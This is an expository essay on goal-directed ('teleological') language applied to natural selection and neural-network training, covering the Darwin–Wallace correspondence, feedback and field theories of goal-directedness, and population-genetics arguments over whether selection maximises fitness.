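# Teleological language about evolution and training processes, and when it misleads

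## Goal talk about evolution and machine training

Teleological language explains or describes something by an end it serves. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and the usual signs of such language in English are phrases like "for", "in order to", "aims at" and "wants". It causes no trouble when people describe each other, because people have aims. People also use it to describe natural selection, Charles Darwin's explanation of how living things come to fit their surroundings, and the training of artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. Neither process has a mind. Biologists and philosophers have argued for more than 160 years over what goal talk about evolution can mean and whether it does harm, and much of that argument also applies to machine training.

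### Process, product and part

"Evolution wants us to reproduce" ascribes a goal to a process. "The model wants reward" ascribes a goal to a product, since training produces a model much as evolution produces an organism. "The heart is for pumping blood" ascribes a goal to part of a product, as does talk of "selfish genes", a phrase popularised by Richard Dawkins, or of a circuit inside a network that is "for" recognising curves.

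Sentences about parts have the longest respectable history. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), an entry last revised in February 2026, run from William Harvey on the chief function of the heart, in 1616, to palaeontologists in 2011 asking whether early feathers served dinosaurs for display or for keeping warm. Nobody supposes that a feather has ambitions. (What "function" does mean here is a harder matter, on which philosophers have several rival theories.)

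The sentence "The network is trying to lower its loss" assigns a goal to the network, which is a product of training. Most speakers mean that the training procedure keeps changing the network so that its errors shrink, which is a fact about the process. The difference is easy to miss, and missing it causes a good deal of confusion.

### The two processes in plain words

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. The variants that leave more offspring then become more common over the generations. Darwin, in *To Asa Gray 29 November [1857]*, gave the example of several varieties of sheep that shared the Cumberland mountains, where one breed did so much better than the rest that it starved them to death. Darwin would say that natural selection "picks out" this breed, though no one chose it.

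Fitness is expected success in leaving descendants or, for a gene, copies. A sturdy ram that lightning kills young was still fit, because fitness depends on expected rather than actual success. "Fitness" also has several technical senses, which are not always consistent.

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text or a picture, coded as numbers, and the weights determine what prediction or action it produces. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless.

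The loss is a number that measures the model's errors on the training data. For a language model, it is high when the model assigns a low probability to the word that comes next in a text. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, in which a program calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest from their current values, makes that change, and repeats the process many times.

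In reinforcement learning, a model acts and a person, a fixed rule or another model scores what it did. This score is called the reward. The training program uses it to set how much more likely to make similar behaviour in future. The reward does not need to be part of the model's input.

### Darwin, Wallace and the "chooser"

Darwin took the word "selection" from animal breeders, who look over their pigeons or racehorses and breed from the ones they like. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, a history of the term based on his correspondence, he was already using it as a heading in an 1842 outline of the theory. The word implies that someone is choosing, and Darwin wanted the comparison with breeding without that implication.

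Before *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, the Harvard botanist Asa Gray had already objected to Darwin's use of natural selection "as an agent". Darwin answered that he used the term as a geologist uses "denudation", the wearing away of land, to express the result of several combined actions. He explained that it was short for the tendency of any slightly useful variation to survive in a severe struggle for life, together with its tendency to pass to offspring. This is a good defence because Darwin could say what the phrase stood for without referring to anyone choosing.

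Readers still found the phrase "natural selection" confusing. The physician Henry Holland complained that it could mean a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will. Darwin, in *To Charles Lyell 6 June [1860]*, conceded to his geologist friend that it was a "bad term" but thought that changing it would only add to the confusion. "Natural preservation" sounded to him like a truism and would have lost the link with breeding.

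Darwin publicly answered objections to the term "natural selection" in the third edition of the *Origin* (1861). Some readers had imagined that selection causes variation, and he replied that it implies only the preservation of useful variations that happen to occur. He admitted that the term is literally a misnomer (a "false term" in editions from 1869 on). But he pointed out that chemists speak of "elective affinities" although an acid doesn't choose its base, and that nobody objects when an author describes gravity "as ruling the movements of the planets". By Nature he meant "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws". He predicted that people would forget such superficial objections once they were a little familiar with the term. Darwin Online prints the passage with its variants across editions.

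In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently and supported the theory, told Darwin of two more critics who had misunderstood it. An anonymous reviewer had charged Darwin with failing to see that natural selection needs the constant watching of an intelligent "chooser", and the French philosopher Paul Janet seemed to think it needed "thought & direction". Wallace blamed the term itself, Darwin's repeated comparison with human breeders, and his habit of personifying nature. Not all of Wallace's examples were exact. The letter's editors point out that the *Origin* never describes nature as "preferring", though it does describe natural selection as "favouring the good and rejecting the bad". Wallace proposed using Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. He thought it stated the facts plainly, whereas "natural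 selection" was a metaphor and a slightly inaccurate one, since nature mostly exterminates the worst variations and hardly selects special ones.

Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July [1866]*, agreed that Spencer's phrase had merits but objected that it cannot serve as a noun governing a verb. It is awkward to write that survival of the fittest preserves a variation, as one can write of natural selection. He added that "natural selection" was already in use everywhere, and that whether it lasted would depend on the survival of the fittest. The grammatical objection is shrewd, but it partly supports Wallace's case. Darwin wanted to keep a term that could be the subject of verbs of action, and readers kept mistaking that subject for an agent.

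Darwin eventually used both "natural selection" and "survival of the fittest". The fifth edition of the *Origin*, published in 1869, has the new phrase in the heading of the fourth chapter, seven times in that chapter's text and six times elsewhere. The new phrase was misread too. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* recounts that James Martineau took it in 1871 to mean survival of the better, and that many people since have taken it to mean survival of the strongest. Even Wallace, when he offered Darwin a corrected sentence, still personified Nature in the phrase "the being she tends", and he admitted that he was "very apt" to personify. Better wording helps a little, but readers can still infer things the writer did not mean.

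Wallace also criticised Darwin for using "natural selection" in two senses, a problem separate from the term's suggestion of a mind. Darwin sometimes meant a process, the preservation of favourable variations, and sometimes its result, the change that this preservation produces. He called the criticism unanswerable and said he did not believe anyone else had ever noticed the problem.

Darwin's comparison with gravity seems sound as a defence of the grammar, but people don't reason from "gravity rules the planets" to what the planets want, or to whether gravity intended the solar system. Selection is easier to misread because it produces eyes and wings, which look planned, and before Darwin the best explanation available was that somebody had planned them. Readers are therefore already half inclined to take the metaphor literally, and Darwin's other comparison, with breeders, inclines them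 further.

Machine training resembles breeding in that people make the choices. Engineers pick the loss or the reward, and they have purposes in the ordinary sense. In the introduction to *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), Darwin separates breeders who work towards a preconceived idea from those who keep the animals they prize and destroy the rest, with no thought of improving the breed. Both change the breed greatly. So people can make the choices that drive a process without choosing its outcome. Even when a breeder does have a purpose, the pigeon does not share it. Similarly, "This model is for answering questions" can be true of what the model's builders intended without settling what goals, if any, the model itself has.

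### Mayr's four complaints

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr collected four existing objections to teleology in biology in a 1988 book. Teleological notions seem to posit a special life force. They seem to need backward causation, with a future outcome explaining a present trait. For both reasons, they seem to conflict with mechanistic explanation. They also attribute the action of a mind where there is none.

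Mayr mostly reported these complaints rather than making them himself. Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, gave an academic discussion group extracts from the 1988 book. In those extracts, the complaints are tests that acceptable teleological language has to pass, and the first concerns theological and metaphysical doctrines in general. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, argued that the complaints do not hold against modern biologists. His own view rests on the difference between process and product. A bird setting off on migration acts purposefully because a program in its genes and nervous system directs it, but natural selection, he wrote, is "definitely not" purposive. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, drew a similar distinction, treating selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures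 found in organisms. This distinction is hard to maintain in prose. A few paragraphs before his "definitely not", Mayr described natural selection as doing "its best" to favour programs that raise fitness.

Which of the four does a modern speaker risk? Hardly the first. Nobody who says that a network is trying to lower its loss suspects a vital force in the graphics cards. Conflict with mechanism is nearly as remote, since the training procedure is itself a program that an engineer can read line by line. (What goes on inside the trained network is much harder to read, but that is a gap in knowledge and no sign of a missing mechanism.)

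Goal talk can imply backward causation. "Fish evolved sturdy fins in order to walk on land" makes a later use explain an earlier change, but selection could only have preserved those fins for what they did at the time. Gradient descent has the same limit, because each step depends on the loss near the present weights. An ability that would be very useful once complete does not affect training until some small change towards it begins to help. Mayr argued that a migrating bird's goal does not lie in the future, because it is in a program that exists before the flight begins. Evolution has no such program, and on Mayr's account adaptedness is a result after the fact.

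The fourth complaint is now the one people encounter most, and whether it is justified depends on what is being described. Anyone who means literally that natural selection, gradient descent, a heart or a gene wants something has made the mistake. Other products of evolution and training have to be judged case by case, because the complaint applies only where there is no mind, and some products of evolution plainly have minds. Whether a trained model has anything that deserves to be called wanting depends on the model. The mindlessness of training does not settle the question, since evolution is also mindless and it produced people.

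The encyclopedia adds a fifth complaint from other writers, that teleological claims are untestable. The complaint applies to anyone who explains whatever a model does by saying that it wants reward, because no behavior could count against that explanation.

### What a goal sentence licenses

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes two broad ways to interpret purpose talk in biology. "Teleomentalists" treat the purposes of minds as the primary model, and most of them, apart from creationists, regard purpose talk in biology as a loose metaphor that the science could drop without real loss. "Teleonaturalists" look for facts that don't involve anyone's intentions, such as a history of selection, that would make the talk true. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether goal attributions are objective fact,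 anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. The heuristic option is a further possibility, in which thinking in terms of goals helps people find things out whether or not it is literally true.

A speaker can hold any of these views and still draw the wrong conclusion from a sentence about goals. Mayr's complaints are about individual sentences, but the worst errors tend to happen when people infer one sentence from another. The main question is therefore which conclusions a goal sentence supports and which it only seems to support.

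If "evolution wants us to reproduce" means that heritable traits which raise reproductive success tend to spread, it supports some expectations about which traits a population will have. It does not show that people want children, let alone that they should. Many people do want children, but we know that from studying people. Similarly, if "the network is trying to lower its loss" describes training, it gives some reason to expect few errors on data like the training data. It is a further claim that the finished model pursues low loss, or reward, as its own goal, and at least some of the evidence for that claim must come from the model itself.

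## What makes a process goal-directed

A thermostat has no mind, but it seems fair to say that it aims to keep the room at 20 degrees. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have tried to say what would make such a statement literally true. If any of their proposals is right, talk of the aims of natural selection or training is not false merely because these processes have no mind. Four cases are useful for testing the proposals. Most people would call a homing missile goal-directed, and probably a thermostat wired to a heater, but not a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl or light taking the quickest path between two points.

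### Steering by error

One proposal came out of work on anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the short essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) to that work.

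"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive when the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its movement doesn't tend towards any final state.

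Unlike the clock, the torpedo has negative feedback, meaning that the gap between its position and the target's controls its steering in a way that shrinks the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. The rudder responds to the current gap, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

A process guided by feedback can still miss its goal. If a machine overshoots, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, and without enough damping it overshoots further the other way. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

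Some aimed behaviour has no feedback once it is under way. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. The essay is slightly awkward here because it classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also holds that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback. Presumably the snake's sight of the frog before the strike counts as the required signal.

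The thermostat and the missile both pass the feedback test. The marble fails because it is passive, using only the energy that someone gave it by lifting or pushing it. Light fails because it has no error signal.

The difficulty is that a process can't receive a signal from a goal that doesn't exist. Okasha gives the example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. He also argues that behaviour falls far short of settling which goal, if any, a process has. Suppose a missile chases a decoy flare. Its goal may have been the aircraft, or it may have been the hottest thing in view, since it gets excellent feedback from the flare. Until the flare appeared, the missile would have steered the same way with either goal.

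### The same end from many starts

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for marks of goal-directedness that would apply to people, simpler organisms and machines. Two became standard, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it keeps moving toward that end when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was mammals' blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

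A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns if someone flicks it. Nagel admitted that without a further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed. He therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one could occur alongside any value of the others.

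In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considered six versions of this remedy and rejected them all. Requiring two independent variables excludes an ideal pendulum but admits one hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum but admits a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to work together as well excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the blood.

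Nagel later required that the balance between disturbance and recovery come from the system's own structure. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. If someone disconnects it, the engine's speed and the spread of the arms are no longer linked. Bedau replied that the bowl meets this requirement too, since someone can smash it. He also argued that requiring more roundabout causes doesn't help, because a pendulum whose length depended on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge would still not be goal-directed.

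Bedau argues that the marble isn't goal-directed because its behaviour benefits no one. On his account, if the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would roll exactly as before. This seems more persuasive about functions than about goals. Okasha illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers, which are for something, although it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A missile that turns round and heads for the ship that fired it is still homing, even though this benefits nobody aboard. Whether a process benefits anyone is also a separate question from where it tends to end up, and someone can answer either without the other.

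### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and count a marble in a bowl as very slightly goal-directed. In their "field theory", a thing behaves persistently and plastically because it sits inside a larger structure, a field, that directs it wherever it is. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by tracking the earth's magnetic field, which surrounds it however far it strays. A field can also be solid, like the sloping bank that sends rain back into a lake. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose ways to measure goal-directedness and leave the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for later.

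Some experiments support the theory. Dung beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled their dung away from the pile in a straight line, but beetles that researchers had fitted with small shields to hide the night sky could not. In work by the biologist Michael Levin, electrical manipulation made a flatworm without its head and tail regrow with a head at each end. It regrew both heads again after later cuts, with no change to its genes.

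These results show that a mechanism inside a gene or a beetle's brain isn't the whole explanation, but not that the field supplies the goal. Babcock and McShea's claim that the magnetic field is the turtle's only source of information about its route to the beach seems too strong. Turtles from different beaches swim through the same magnetic field to different places, so something in each turtle must account for the difference. Similarly, the Milky Way could guide a beetle towards the dung as well as away from it.

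In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that field theory classifies too many physical processes as teleological. He separates "terminal" processes, which run towards higher entropy, from "targeted" ones, which stay away from equilibrium by exploiting that same tendency. A marble coming to rest is terminal, while a living thing uses energy to keep itself going and produces some of its own guidance. This difference is real and excludes the marble, but it may also exclude the missile, which burns fuel but does nothing to maintain itself. The distinction therefore seems to identify life more than goal-directedness in general.

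| Case | Negative feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and heater | Yes | Yes | Unclear: the surrounding air carries the temperature, but the dial fixes the end |
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes, without a further condition | Yes, minimally |
| Light taking the quickest path | No | No | No: air and water bend it, but towards no particular end |
| Homing missile | Yes | Yes | Yes: radiation from the target surrounds it |

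### The word "teleonomic"

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems. He wanted biologists to be able to recognise end-directedness without committing themselves to Aristotelian teleology "as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011). A biologist could then report that turtles swim home without implying that the beach pulls them there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the feedback account with inspiring the term.

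Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, found this definition too negative and restricted "teleonomic" to systems that run on a program, or code of information. By his definition, a migrating bird and a programmed computer are teleonomic, but natural selection is not. So a writer who calls something teleonomic may mean only that it is end-directed or, more strongly, that a program controls it.

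The stronger claim has problems. Nagel pointed out that the knee reflex is programmed but does not seem goal-directed. Okasha adds that a genome is less like a fixed set of instructions than Mayr supposed, because the activity of genes often depends on their surroundings. He thinks a more promising feature common to goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal, consciously or not. On that view, a salmon can still be heading for a stream that no longer exists.

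### Minimising without representing

A process can minimise a quantity although nothing in it represents that quantity. Let U be the marble's potential energy, which depends on its height, m its mass, v its speed and c the strength of friction. Ignoring the marble's spin, its total energy is E = U + ½mv², and this changes at the rate

dE/dt = −cv².

The right-hand side is never positive, so the energy falls whenever the marble moves, until the marble comes to rest. In a simple bowl, it stops at the lowest point. But the marble responds only to gravity, friction and the slope beneath it. If the bowl has two dips, the marble can settle in the shallower one, and a deeper dip elsewhere has no effect on it.

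Light is an even clearer case. Suppose that a lamp hangs at height a above a pond and a coin lies at depth b, a horizontal distance d away. If light crosses the surface at distance x from the point below the lamp, its journey takes

T(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are its speeds in air and water. The time is shortest where the slope of T is zero, which gives sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂, with both angles measured from the vertical. This is the ordinary law of refraction. It looks as though the light must have compared the routes in advance and chosen the quickest.

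A minimum principle can be exactly true of something that has no tendency towards an end. Suppose a lamp shines on a coin underwater. The lamp sends light in all directions, and every ray bends at the surface by the same rule. One ray reaches the coin, and its path is the quickest from lamp to coin. If the coin is moved, that ray still goes to the coin's old position, and a different ray reaches the new one. The person doing the calculation chooses the coin as the endpoint. In general, the law requires only that small changes to the path make almost no difference to the time, so with some curved mirrors the path light takes is not the quickest.

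### Four properties in "aims at"

"Aims at" tends to bundle together four properties, which can come apart.

A system tends towards an end if it reaches the same state, or a narrow range of states, from many starting points. The marble has only this tendency.

A system that returns to its end after a disturbance has corrected itself only if the gap between its actual state and that end controlled an adjustment that closed the gap, and the system's own energy powered the adjustment. Capraru draws a similar distinction in *Teleological functional explanations*. Many systems have attractors, which are sets of states they tend to end up in, but only some reach them partly because they are disposed to adjust to circumstances. A thermostat corrects without foresight, since it does nothing about a cold night until the room has cooled. The Sun also corrects without foresight. If its core produces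 energy too fast, the core expands and cools, and the nuclear reactions slow down. None of Bedau's pendulums would meet the condition for correction, but the Sun does, even though hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

A system has foresight when a forecast of what will happen affects what it does now. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted an amoeba, which follows the source it reacts to, with a cat, which runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A system can appear to have foresight without making a forecast. Many homing missiles, for example, intercept a moving target by turning until the direction to the target stops changing. Portia spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey as if they had planned the route, but Okasha reports experiments in which they were following a simple rule about horizontal lines in view.

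A representation of the goal is an inner state that stands for the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor is an example of foresight without such a representation. The device was designed to calculate an aircraft's future position, but nothing in that calculation stands for shooting the aircraft down, and the same calculation could be used to aim a camera.

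A system can have a later property on this list without having an earlier one. A thermostat's dial setting is arguably a very simple representation of an end, although the thermostat has no foresight. A person may spend forty years longing to write a novel and never write a page.

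## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

If natural selection has a goal, the obvious candidate is maximising fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes three ecology textbooks that describe selection as either maximising fitness or designing individuals to maximise it. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that this is justified as a general claim.

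Part of the disagreement is about what "maximise" means. It can mean that a population's average fitness is as high as possible, or that each organism does as well as it can with the options it has. Either claim can be about the equilibrium evolution reaches or the direction of change. Birch distinguishes these four claims and finds problems with all of them.

### One generation of selection

The simplest case is a large population of organisms that reproduce asexually, so that offspring are copies of their parent. Let p be the fraction of the population that belongs to some type. Let w be that type's fitness, meaning the average number of surviving offspring per member, and let w̄ be the average fitness of the whole population. In the next generation the type's fraction is

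p′ = p · w/w̄.

This is the replicator rule, and it follows from counting offspring. In a population of N organisms, the type has pN members, who leave pNw offspring in total, while the whole population leaves Nw̄. Dividing the first number by the second gives p′. A type therefore becomes more common if its fitness is above average and rarer if it is below.

If each type's fitness never changes, the average has to rise. Suppose half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, so the average is 2. After one generation the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population, and the average is 2.5. It keeps rising until only the fitter type is left. Most people have this picture in mind when they say that selection maximises fitness.

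### A population that selection makes worse off

Often, though, an organism's fitness depends on which other types are in the population. Suppose each organism meets one partner at random, and the encounter determines how many surviving offspring it leaves. A cooperator leaves 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 if its partner defects. A defector leaves 5 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects.

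If a population starts with 90% cooperators, their fitness is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and the defectors' fitness is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. The cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84%, under the replicator rule. Both types now meet more defectors, and the average fitness drops to about 2.82.

| Generation | Cooperators | Average fitness |
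|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

The decline never reverses. When the fraction of cooperators is p, their fitness is 3p and the defectors' is 1 + 4p, so defectors are always ahead by 1 + p. The average is 1 + 3p − p², which falls whenever p falls. The population ends with everyone leaving 1 offspring, although a population of cooperators would leave 3 each. Selection alone produces this result, since the example includes no mutation, chance variation or environmental change.

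In one sense the defectors at the end are still maximising. A lone cooperator among them would leave no offspring, so each defector is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and Birch points out that average fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. Fisher himself constructed an example in which average fitness falls, as it does in the population above. The theorem seems to rule out such cases, because a variance is never negative.

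George Price showed in 1972 that the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. In the game, this is the change that would occur if each type's fitness stayed at its old value and only the proportions changed. The cooperators' share drops by 0.059, and the defectors who replace them are fitter by 1.9, so the average would rise by 0.112. This equals the variance in fitness divided by the average, 0.325/2.89, as the theorem requires. But both types do worse among more defectors, which lowers the average by 0.187. The total change is 0.112 − 0.187 = −0.075.

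Sexual reproduction complicates the first part, because parents pass on genes and not whole combinations of genes. Fisher's solution was to draw the straight line that best predicts an organism's fitness from the number of copies it carries of a gene variant. The variance of these predicted values is the additive genetic variance, σ²A. For separate generations, the theorem is then

partial change in w̄ = σ²A / w̄,

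where the partial change is what would happen if genes changed in frequency but kept their old average effects on fitness. With the usual rules of inheritance and no mutation, this holds for any number of genes and any pattern of mating.

Biologists still argue about whether the partial change should be called the effect of natural selection. Grafen (2018) argues that it should in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Selection has no foresight, so he thinks a measure of it should leave out how this year's changes will affect next year's fitnesses. He also excludes changes from reshuffling genes into new combinations, since these can alter average fitness even when no organism has an advantage over another.

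Birch rejects this reading. Selection made the defectors more common, which lowered everyone's fitness, so it seems odd to attribute the gain of 0.112 to selection and the loss of 0.187 to something else. Okasha had suggested describing the partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment, counting the other genes in the population as part of that environment. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment in cases like this one, because it changes the environment.

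The two sides agree on the numbers. Grafen accepts that selection can lower average fitness, and he leaves open whether organisms act as if they were maximising fitness. Whichever label is better, Fisher's theorem does not show whether a population's average fitness will rise, because it does not give the total change in average fitness.

### The Price equation

Price also found an equation for the change in any trait that someone can measure:

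Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is an organism's value for the trait, such as its height, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The first term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait, and it covers differences in reproduction. It is positive if organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the second term, E(wΔz), Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring. The term is the average of that difference over all parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

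In the game, let z be 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. The first term is −0.059 and the second is zero, because offspring copy their parents' strategy. Their sum is the drop in cooperation that the replicator rule gave. Now let z be fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the first term is 0.112. The second is −0.187, because offspring have lower fitness than their parents did. For example, cooperators averaged 2.7 offspring, but their offspring will average 2.52.

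The Price equation is a way of accounting for change in a trait, and it applies equally well to fitness, height or the number of spots on a wing. It does not require any particular trait to increase.

### When selection does optimise something

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb through a landscape in which height stands for average fitness. This picture is accurate if a single gene matters, mating is random, the types differ only in their chances of survival, and those chances don't depend on how common each type is. Average fitness then rises, and stable populations sit on peaks. But according to *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, even a population that climbs doesn't usually take the steepest route.

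The idea that selection moves a population towards a peak in fitness can fail completely when two genes are involved. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model in which every combination of two genes had a fixed fitness, yet average fitness fell and the population came to rest far from any peak. Moran concluded that there was no landscape to climb. This can happen because sexual reproduction separates gene variants that work well together. If variant A works well only with variant B, a parent with both may thrive but pass on A without B, and A may then harm the offspring.

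Even when a population is at a fitness peak, many of its members can have low fitness. Suppose that organisms with one copy of A and one of a rival variant, B, have fitness 2, while those with two copies of the same variant have fitness 1. If everyone starts with one of each, random mating produces a next generation in which only half do, so average fitness drops from 2 to 1.5 and stays there. This is the highest average that random mating allows, but half the organisms have fitness 1. Sickle-cell anaemia is a real example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia.

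Crowding also affects whether selection maximises fitness. In *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) concluded that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between evolution and ecology is "of a particularly simple kind". In slides for a talk of the same name, Metz and colleagues point out that users of optimisation models implicitly assume a constant fitness landscape.

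Where the feedback is simple enough, what selection optimises depends on how crowding acts. Compare two types in an uncrowded place:

| | Births per year | Deaths per year | Growth rate (births − deaths) | Lifetime offspring (births ÷ deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow type | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Fast type | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.67 |

If crowding adds the same amount to everyone's death rate, the fast type wins. An extra 0.1 deaths per year stops the slow type from growing, but the fast type still grows. If crowding instead cuts everyone's birth rate by the same proportion, the slow type wins. Halving births holds the slow type steady, while the fast type has 0.25 births and 0.3 deaths per year, so it dies out. Selection can therefore maximise the growth rate, as in the first case, or lifetime offspring, as in the second, a result that Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit to Mylius and Diekmann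 in 1995. If each type does best when it is rare, no fixed score can rank the types, so selection has no such score to maximise.

Grafen has tried to connect selection with optimisation at the level of individuals. In 2002 he proved four links between changes in gene frequency and how well organisms do compared with the best phenotype available, a phenotype being an organism's actual features and behaviour:

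- If every organism has the best phenotype, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
- If all organisms fall equally short of the best, selection has nothing to act on yet, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared.
- If some organisms do better than others, the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
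- If there are no fitness differences and no alternative that would spread, every organism has the best phenotype.

These proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, that all individuals face the same environmental problems, and that other organisms don't affect an individual's fitness. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour using inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

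Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that evolution settles where organisms maximise fitness. A population in which everyone has one copy of allele A and one of allele B passes Grafen's test for having nothing left to select, but it leaves that state within a generation. The sickle-cell equilibrium fails the test but is stable. Having nothing left to select is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be stable. This seems a decisive objection to treating the links as a general proof of maximisation, and Grafen himself had drawn attention to such cases.

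Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar" theory makes a more limited claim. A population may make several temporary stops that depend on genetic details, and new mutations may later get it moving again. For example, a mutation that protected people against malaria without ever causing anaemia could end the sickle-cell equilibrium. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium, but a population will reach it only if suitable mutations arise and the environment stays much the same for long enough, and no theorem can guarantee either.

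### A measure or a target

On another view, fitness measures how intense selection is, so it isn't something selection could aim at. Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, examined four definitions of fitness and concluded that each measures this intensity. He also restated evolutionary theory without the word "fitness", which is needed only to describe how strong selection was. In his version, selection happens when different genes reproduce at different rates and the difference isn't due to chance. Selection changes gene frequencies when other causes don't cancel it out. It has often done so, and it has produced most species.

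Being able to describe selection without the word "maximise" doesn't settle much by itself, since an engineer could also describe every movement of a homing missile without mentioning a target. The replicator rule gives a better reason to doubt that selection aims at a high level of fitness. It depends only on the ratio w/w̄, so if every type's fitness doubled, or fell by nine tenths, their shares of the population would change exactly as before. Kimbrough notes that a type can have the highest relative fitness in a population that is rapidly dying out.

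In a population of constant size, average fitness can't rise, because each organism leaves one surviving descendant on average, before and after a thousand generations of adaptation. In Grafen's simulations with a fixed population size, average fitness doesn't change from year to year, although the favoured gene spreads just as it would in a growing population.

Whether natural selection maximises fitness also depends on which definition of fitness is meant. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, by Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, discusses an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or wait in the soil. Suppose that half of all years are droughts, that a germinating seed leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a drought, and that waiting seeds always survive. A plant line whose seeds all germinate averages 2 seeds per seed per year, but the first drought wipes it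 out. If only a third germinate, the line doubles in a good year and shrinks to two thirds in a drought. Its yearly average is only 1.33, but it grows in the long run. In the paper's simulations, the germination rate most likely to take over a finite population was even lower than the rate that gave the fastest long-run growth. Smith and colleagues expressly do not claim that evolution maximises fitness under any definition.

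The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* treats fitness as the central explanatory concept of Darwin's theory. This need not conflict with Kimbrough's view, because a quantity can be central to an explanation without being a target. Explaining the weather requires air pressure, for example, but the weather has no target pressure.

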